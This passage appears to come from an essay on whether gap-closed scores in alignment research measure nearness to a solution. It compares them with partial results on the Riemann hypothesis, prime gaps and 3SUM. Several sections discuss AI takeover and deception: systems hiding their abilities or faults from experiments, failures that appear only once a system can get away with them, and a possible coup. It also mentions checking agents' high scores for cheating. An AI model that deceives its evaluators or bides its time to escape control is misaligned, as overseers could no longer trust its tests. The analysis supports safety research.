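The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes every decision wrong, and no other faults. Its average failure rate is 1%, the same as for the model in the table, but its chance of making 1,000 decisions without a failure is 99% instead of 0.004%.

An average can also improve while the worst failure stays the same. Imagine a model that mishandles 10% of ordinary requests and every request of one dangerous kind, which makes up a thousandth of the test. A method that fixes all of the ordinary failures closes 99% of the gap, and the model still fails every time on the dangerous kind. (The loss that a sparse autoencoder adds on ordinary text can likewise hide damage on unusual prompts.)

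In practice, a test may not include any dangerous cases. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. He proposes four steps towards good behaviour on these inputs, the first of which is to make sure that the model follows instructions on safe inputs. Experimenters can't safely test dangerous inputs, so a benchmark score mostly measures progress on that first step.

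Even for ordinary failures, very low failure rates take many tests to verify. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such tests, the rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, the model would have about a 5% chance of passing another 1,000 tests without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% takes around 300,000 tests without a failure, and those tests must resemble the situations the model will face.

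### How much can people learn beforehand?

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn much from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano expects a lot of useful feedback because researchers already have small models of alignment failures, as well as interpretability standards they can't yet meet.

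He also thinks it very unlikely that a single failure would suddenly doom humanity. Before any AI can overpower humanity with exotic technology, slightly weaker systems will exist, and they will have either done great harm in more ordinary ways or advanced human research enormously. Training selects for impressive work, which makes it hard for a system to hide its abilities for long.

Christiano thinks a catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup rather than a gradual, correctable failure. He also thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. One commenter on his post was more hopeful about commercial pressure, since nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. Such pressure would push companies to fix the failures that customers notice, but not a failure that first appears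 when a system can get away with it.

The two sides also disagree about whether a system's capability will grow too fast for the methods that correct it. Yudkowsky expects a drastic change when systems become much more intelligent, with many safeguards failing at about the same time. Christiano replies that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so no method has to survive a single huge jump. Soares doubts that training will keep up, because an AI might gain abilities in ways that training doesn't correct. He compares this to modern people, who get most of their abilities from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes.

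Deception is the hardest case, because a system that hides its faults would make experiments on other alignment problems unreliable. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after deception does. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that the later problems matter only if researchers solve deception, and that they could then study those problems too.

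I doubt experiments on current models could settle this, since both sides expect current methods to do fairly well on those models.

### Does anyone have to align a superintelligence directly?

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) for a less demanding goal. He says people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, instead of having to align a superintelligence themselves. He reasons that people can read and understand such a model's work because it is in their own field, and that the model could solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence if humans could have.

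If Leike is right, PGR and similar measures matter more than the all-or-nothing argument implies. Automated researchers need measurable progress, and he names PGR as one way to measure it. In that case, PGR only has to help people and models find better methods for the next system, which is less demanding than tracking the distance to a safe superintelligence.

As part of his evidence, Leike reports that Anthropic used some simple training data to reduce one kind of misbehaviour, agentic misalignment, to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. A rate near zero on an evaluation is a good result, but it is weak evidence that a model behaves well 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models write. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can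 inspect or fully trust.

His plan still has a critical try, but with an earlier and weaker system. A reader points out in a comment on his post that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model may share the same subtle error of judgement. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check a powerful system's proposals at all. Christiano thinks they could, because verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

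Developers may also find it hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more capable than people, a worry raised in the discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. Progress could be gradual and predictable up to that point and then jump to superintelligence, which would leave Leike's researchers little time to do their work.

### Risk in degrees

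Many researchers who take the danger seriously describe it as a probability that research can lower. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano supposed that much better theory, information and preparation might cut the risk from 10% to 5%. An additional researcher who contributes a thousandth of that change would lower the risk by one in 20,000, which Christiano considered worthwhile. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls risk "very elastic to how much people try" and thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will and investment in safety.

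Christiano has become much more alarmed since then. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. In a November 2026 interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that the risk over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

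Christiano's views have changed less than it may seem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano now expects the danger sooner, but he has not adopted the claim that partial progress is worthless. A short deadline does weaken one of his replies, because it leaves less time to learn from experiments before the critical try.

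Others have changed their views less, or in the opposite direction. In January 2026 Leike said he was more optimistic than ever, but stressed that the work wasn't finished. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, still expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution. According to the *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

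### A threshold in an unknown place

Grant that there is a threshold, below which a method is worth nothing and above which it is worth *V*. If nobody knows where the threshold is, the expected value of closing a share *x* of the gap is

$$E(x) = V \times \Pr(\text{threshold} \le x)$$

Moving from *x*₁ to *x*₂ is worth *V* times the probability that the threshold lies between them. Expected value can therefore rise smoothly with progress even though the outcome is all-or-nothing. How it rises depends entirely on beliefs about where the threshold lies. The table gives the share of *V* that each stretch of progress is worth under four such beliefs.

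| Belief about the threshold | 0 to 50% | 50 to 90% | 90 to 99% | 99 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100% | 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| Half as above, half exactly at 100% | 25% | 20% | 4.5% | 50.5% |
| Equally likely at any number of nines from one to six | 6% | 14% | 20% | 60% |
| Certainly at 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Under the first belief, each percentage point closed counts equally, and under the last, progress counts only once the whole gap is closed. The nines in the third row come from the earlier failure-rate table, where 0% closed is one nine and 99.999% closed is six.

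The first and third rows both spread belief about the threshold evenly, but over different scales. The first 90% of progress is worth 90% of *V* in the first row and 20% in the third. So having no idea where the threshold is doesn't justify treating every percentage point alike. Someone who thinks in terms of failure rates over many decisions has reason to prefer the third row.

Christiano works on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thinks "you can get a lot of survival probability from easier worlds", where a modest method would be enough. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, illustrates the disagreement with a graph by Chris Olah, his colleague at Anthropic, showing three distributions over how hard AI safety might be. Hubinger considers current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

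Yudkowsky's side can accept all of this. Christiano says he and Yudkowsky agree that people should maximise the log odds of success, even if things look hopeless. By that measure, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. This is compatible with a sharp threshold for success, because progress is measured by the chance of crossing the threshold.

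Soares's main complaint is that researchers are closing the wrong gaps. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he says that he doesn't consider alignment extraordinarily hard technically, and that he is pessimistic largely because so few people work on its central difficulties. He would be more hopeful if a hundred largely unrelated attempts each addressed them. If each had an independent 2% chance of complete success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%. A hundred projects that could each close at most 80% of some easier gap might add nothing. A funder with this view would care more about a project's chance of complete success than about the fraction of a gap it would close on average.

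### The method and the measurement

An experiment can be valuable even if the method it tests never becomes useful. When Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answers to the prompts, plain training recovered almost none of the gap. Researchers learned more about the danger of imitation from that failure than they would have from another high score on the ordinary questions.

A score is stronger evidence that a method will keep working if methods that later fail are less likely to get the same score. Suppose a researcher gives a method a 30% chance of working on a very capable system. The method then passes a test that 95% of methods that will work would pass, but so would 90% of those that won't. The researcher should raise the estimate only to 31%. If only 30% of the methods that won't work would pass, the estimate should rise to 58%.

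The most persuasive part of the all-or-nothing argument doesn't depend on the threshold for success being near 100%. Soares says his model of the problem doesn't predict much more warning than people have already had. If he is right, good results on current systems are about as likely if alignment later fails as if it succeeds, so they should do little to change anyone's view of whether it will succeed.

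Researchers can respond by making dangerous problems appear early, in small and controlled versions. Yudkowsky accepts that this could help if researchers can foresee the problems that matter, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still work in the real case. He thinks all of that sounds difficult. But partial success is still useful, because each problem researchers reproduce is one they no longer have to discover on the critical try.

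A score can also lead to harm if a developer misreads it, even when the method has really improved. Under the third belief in the table, a method that has closed 90% of the gap has a 20% chance of being past the threshold. A developer who would otherwise have waited might release the system because 90% sounds nearly finished, and so take an 80% risk of catastrophe.

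## Did partial results in mathematics show how near a proof was?

A mathematical conjecture has an exact standard of complete success, and many partial results towards famous conjectures are numbers. If a percentage can ever show how far a field is from fully solving a problem, it should do so in mathematics. Several long-open questions were settled in the autumn of 2026, so one can compare the earlier partial results with what happened next.

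### The share of zeros on the critical line

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and extends to every complex number *s* except 1. Its important zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and they determine how irregularly the primes are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann thought it very likely that they all have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on a single vertical line, the critical line.

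Number theorists couldn't prove this for all the zeros, so they proved it for a growing share of them.

| Date | Author | Share of zeros proved to be on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Hardy | Infinitely many zeros, but possibly 0% of them |
| 1942 | Selberg | A small positive share that he didn't calculate |
| 1974 | Levinson | 33.3% |
| 1989 | Conrey | 40% |
| 2020 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | 41.7% |
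| August 2026 | Claude | 67.2% |

This history comes from *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's language model. Between 1974 and 2020, every improvement in the proven share of zeros on the critical line used Levinson's method. Together these improvements added 8.3 percentage points in 46 years. At that rate, reaching 100% would have taken another 320 years.

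The jump in August came from a different method. According to Scientific American, a team at Anthropic had prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude quickly gave up and worked on the share instead.

It started from an argument that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. A zero has multiplicity *m* if the function vanishes there *m* times over, and a simple zero has *m* = 1. Suppose there are *N* zeros in some range, counted with multiplicity, so that the multiplicities add up to *N*. Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and showed that their squares add up to at most about 4/3 of *N*. Since 2*m* − *m*² is 1 for a simple zero, 0 for a double zero and negative for any other,

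$$\text{simple zeros} \;\ge\; \sum (2m - m^2) \;\ge\; 2N - \tfrac{4}{3}N = \tfrac{2}{3}N$$

Claude found a way to drop the assumption. It put the zeros into a matrix in which zeros on the line and pairs of zeros off the line have different effects, then used a similar inequality for matrices to show that at least two thirds of the zeros are on the line. Small refinements to the argument raised this bound to 67.2%.

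The same paper calculates that, for simple zeros, no argument using only the same information as this method can prove a share above 68.2%. Reaching 70%, 80% or 90% this way would require increasingly detailed information about how zeros are spaced, beyond anything known at the time. Of the full hypothesis, Claude writes, "Nothing in the method distinguishes between 'two thirds' and 'all'."

When Anthropic announced the result, it said it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof. That was a sensible reading of the mathematics, but it didn't show how soon a proof would come. An Anthropic mathematician released one 102 days after the date on the paper. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

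### Why 100% would not have been enough

Even a proof that 100% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line would leave the Riemann hypothesis open. The percentage is a limit as one counts zeros higher and higher up the critical strip, and infinitely many exceptions can still have a limiting share of zero.

Up to height *T*, there are about

$$\frac{T}{2\pi}\left(\ln\frac{T}{2\pi} - 1\right)$$

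zeros. Imagine one pair of zeros off the line each time the height doubles. Up to a height of a trillion, that makes about 40 pairs among roughly 4 trillion zeros. The share on the line tends to 100%, yet the hypothesis fails infinitely often.

If the hypothesis is true, the usual estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is off by little more than the square root of *x*. A single exception, such as a zero with a real part of 0.9, would make the error reach roughly *x* to the power 0.9 for some arbitrarily large values of *x*. For numbers of around a hundred digits, the error could be about 10⁹⁰ instead of 10⁵⁰.

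The Riemann hypothesis is false if even one nontrivial zero lies off the critical line. The share of zeros proven to lie on the line is an average over all of them, so it can hide exceptions, just as a model's average score can hide one dangerous kind of failure.

### How the November 2026 proof works

Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Claude, on 20 November. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among remainders (such as 1 or 3 after division by 4).

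*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Take a weighted sum over the primes up to *x* and subtract its expected size. Tools from several parts of number theory show that the result is at most *x* to a power barely above 1/2. This holds for every *x* in certain windows from *Y* to *Y* to the power 3/2, and there are such windows arbitrarily far out.
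2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would make the sum swing too widely to stay under that limit. There is therefore no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so there are none to the left of it either.

The first step is the hard part. The bound limits only how high the sum can go, but this is enough because a zero off the line would make the sum swing in both directions.

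None of these steps counts zeros or estimates their share. Rubinstein's working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), likewise deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality for a sum over prime powers, together with two estimates for Dirichlet characters. In both accounts, the proof does not use the line of results from Selberg to Claude's 67.2%.

The claimed proof did depend heavily on other earlier work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That knowledge accumulated the whole time, but the percentage didn't measure it.

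The proof drew partly on work on a stand-in for the real problem. Curves over finite number systems have their own zeta functions, and André Weil proved the corresponding Riemann hypothesis for them in the 1940s. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof for many of these curves. He constructed a function that vanishes many times over at each point of the curve. Such a function can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. Alpöge's argument developed from Stepanov's, but nothing over the ordinary integers vanishes repeatedly in the same way, so it instead uses long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

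The proof has already become much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein and others checked. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) then followed Sernau's arrangement in a written account that relies only on existing literature and doesn't refer to the Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but doesn't derive the main arithmetic bound.

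### Better constants and new ideas

Another measure of progress on the Riemann hypothesis is how small an upper bound *B* number theorists can prove for the real parts of all zeros. The hypothesis is that *B* can be 1/2. Until 2026 nobody could prove any fixed bound below 1, because the known zero-free regions became narrower with height.

On 30 September OpenAI posted a proof for *B* = 7/8. This closed 25% of the gap between the floor of 1 and the ceiling of 1/2, after 167 years in which none of it had been closed. Ten days later, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) adjusted the argument's parameters and lowered *B* from 0.875 to 0.874957, closing another 0.009% of the gap.

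The comparison shows how to tell a new idea from the last refinements of an old one. OpenAI's result gave the first fixed bound. Liu improved it with the same strategy, and proved that no choice of parameters within the same system of estimates could lower it further. Part of the improvement came from feeding each new bound back into the argument to get a slightly lower one. The bounds converged to 0.874957 rather than 1/2, much as a chain of supervised models can settle at a permanent shortfall.

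A reader could have seen an obstacle even without Liu's proof. In OpenAI's argument, the bound depends on how much of a fixed total length goes to certain selected primes:

$$B = \frac{11}{12} - \frac{\ell}{4}$$

Here *ℓ* is their share. OpenAI used 1/6, which gives 7/8. Even if *ℓ* could reach 1, this formula would give only 2/3. In practice, other error terms limit *ℓ* to just above 1/6.

The full proof came 51 days after the 7/8 result. Theta functions appear in both, but the published outlines describe different arguments. Someone who saw the first fixed bound had good reason to expect a proof sooner than they previously had, because the result showed that AI systems were finding new ideas on this problem. But the "25% closed" figure didn't help estimate the date. The share of zeros on the line didn't help either, and the move to a new method in August was more informative than the 25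 points it added.

### Prime gaps and the parity barrier

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved the first finite bound, showing that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Polymath, an online collaboration that Terence Tao organised, quickly lowered the bound, and James Maynard then found a different and more powerful method.

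The table below shows two gap-closed fractions, one calculated from the bounds and one from their logarithms. Both use a floor of 70 million and a ceiling of 2.

| Result | Bound | Gap closed | Gap closed, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2013 | 70,000,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Polymath, 2013 | 4,680 | 99.993% | 55% |
| Maynard, 2013 | 600 | 99.9991% | 67% |
| Polymath, 2014 | 246 | 99.9997% | 72% |
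| Polymath, under a strong unproved assumption | 6 | 99.99999% | 94% |

The floor is also arbitrary. Zhang's result is the most important in the table, but it scores zero because it defines the floor. If the floor were the state of knowledge before Zhang, when no finite bound was known, the gap would be infinite and no later result would have a meaningful percentage.

All the results in the table use sieves, which estimate how many primes a set contains by counting how many of its members are divisible by each small number. In the 1940s, Atle Selberg found that such counts cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number, a barrier that stops the method at the last row.

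To see why this rules out a proof for a gap of 2, let *λ(n)* be 1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Now count each number *n* with the weight

$$w(n) = 1 - \lambda(n)\,\lambda(n+2)$$

The weight is 0 when the two signs agree and 2 when they differ. If *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime, both signs are −1 and the weight is 0, so the weighted collection contains no twin primes. A standard conjecture implies that its divisibility counts are still almost the same as for ordinary numbers. A proof that used only those counts to show that twin primes exist would therefore also apply to the weighted collection, which has none. Polymath adapted this reasoning to show that a pure sieve argument can't lower the bound below 6.

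Chen Jingrun proved that for infinitely many primes *p*, the number *p* + 2 is either prime or a product of two primes. Because of the parity barrier, a sieve alone can't remove the second possibility, even though the result seems very close to the twin prime conjecture.

The barrier limits proofs that rely on one kind of evidence, and mathematicians can sometimes get past it by adding another kind. In 1998 John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec overcame the same barrier when they proved that infinitely many primes have the form *x*² + *y*⁴. They combined a sieve with extra information about how the signs *λ(n)* cancel.

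Even proving the generalized Riemann hypothesis would not by itself improve the bound of 246. The hypothesis implies that primes are very evenly distributed among remainders. Enrico Bombieri and Askold Vinogradov had already proved in 1965 that this is true on average, and the argument for 246 requires only that average result.

### When a tiny improvement settles the question

Two results from October 2026 show the opposite pattern. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* whole numbers add up to zero, and a simple method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, and they used these assumptions to argue that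 many other problems couldn't be solved much faster either.

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The proof came from an internal Anthropic model, and they simplified and strengthened it. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

Any program for 3SUM has to read the whole list, so its exponent can't be below 1. That makes 1 the ceiling, and with 2 as the floor, the new algorithm closes 0.08% of the gap. A program for shortest paths has to write down about *n*² distances, so the ceiling there is 2, and the new algorithm closes 0.05% of the gap. Yet each result completely settled whether its hypothesis was true, because the hypotheses ruled out any such improvement, however small.

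The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent cuts the number of steps by about 1% for a list of a million numbers. To halve the number of steps, the list's length would have to be a 377-digit number.

An older result for shortest paths was far more useful by that standard. In 2014 Ryan Williams divided the *n*³ steps by a factor that grows like 2 to the power of the square root of log *n*. If the constant that his theorem leaves unspecified is 1, the factor is about 22 for a network of a million points, and the new algorithm would save more than his only when *n* has more than a million digits. His result still did not count against the hypothesis, because the factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n* and so left the exponent at 3.

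Refutations are common enough to affect how partial results should be interpreted. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) examined the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on these problems and a quarter of the human results over the past decade. When a conjecture turns out to be false, earlier results in its favour are still true theorems, but they could not have shown how near a proof was, because no proof was possible.

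In the same analysis, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems counted as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for one year was four. A forecaster who had extrapolated from each problem's partial results would have missed this change, because its cause lay outside the individual problems.

### How far the comparison with alignment goes

Levinson's theorem that at least a third of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line is a permanent result about the actual zeta function. A gap-closed fraction in alignment is a measurement on particular models and questions. It can change with the next model, and it applies to the target setting only if the experiment resembles that setting. If even permanent results about the actual problem didn't show how near a proof was, percentages measured in a substitute setting are unlikely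 to show how near a solution to alignment is.

Alignment research faces the same sudden increase in AI ability that made every earlier trend on the Riemann hypothesis obsolete, so that increase doesn't make the hypothesis a bad precedent. On one alignment task, AI agents raised PGR from 23% to 97% in five days. A forecast based on the human researchers' rate of improvement would have failed there too.

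People could draw very different conclusions from the two jumps. Lean's mathematical library already contained an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted, so dozens of people could confirm within a day that a proof established that statement, even though nobody had read the proof in full. Alignment has no such statement, so when the agents reached 97%, the researchers still had to look for cheating and find out whether the methods worked elsewhere. A complete solution to alignment might look much like another very high score until people had studied it for a long time.

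Stepanov's argument is a more hopeful precedent. It worked on a stand-in problem, and decades later its main idea helped with the real one. The weak-to-strong experiments could be useful in the same way if researchers learn why a method works and which features of the experiment it depends on. That explanation would carry over to the real alignment problem even if the percentage of the gap closed changed.

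Mathematicians also often know when a method will stall. The limits on sieves, on Claude's count of zeros and on Liu's value of *B* all follow from asking what information a method uses and what else is consistent with it. Few results of this kind exist for alignment. The closest is Li and Cai's proof about unlabelled data, in which two indistinguishable worlds play much the same role as the weighted collection in the parity barrier. Another is Oliveira and Paquette's limit on how far a student can surpass its teacher. Both results apply to systems much simpler than a language model. OpenAI found a minimum error for sparse autoencoders by fitting a curve to measurements, which suggests a limit but doesn't prove that one exists.

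Researchers could ask the same question about more alignment methods. For example, if training uses only a human supervisor's judgements, a model that imitates the supervisor fits them better than an honest model does. This isn't yet a barrier like Selberg's, because training doesn't choose a model by fit alone. It may favour honest answers if they are easier to learn, and the weak-to-strong results suggest that something like this can happen. To prove a theorem about this, researchers would have to specify when it happens.

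Such a theorem wouldn't show that alignment is impossible. The limit of 68.2% was correct for the method it described, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved by another method. A known barrier is mainly a reason for researchers to stop refining a method and look for a new source of information, such as a few expensive but reliable labels in Li and Cai's case. Without a known barrier, a method that goes from 80% to 85% might eventually reach 100% or might be near its limit. Progress can still be valuable when nobody knows the threshold for success, but a rising score doesn't show that the method can reach it.

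The 3SUM result suggests that small numbers can be useful in alignment too, for refuting claims that something is impossible. A PGR of 5% would refute the claim that a model can never learn more than its supervisor's labels contain, provided that the gain is larger than the noise and comes from the training. Likewise, a single successful jailbreak would refute the claim that a model can't be jailbroken.
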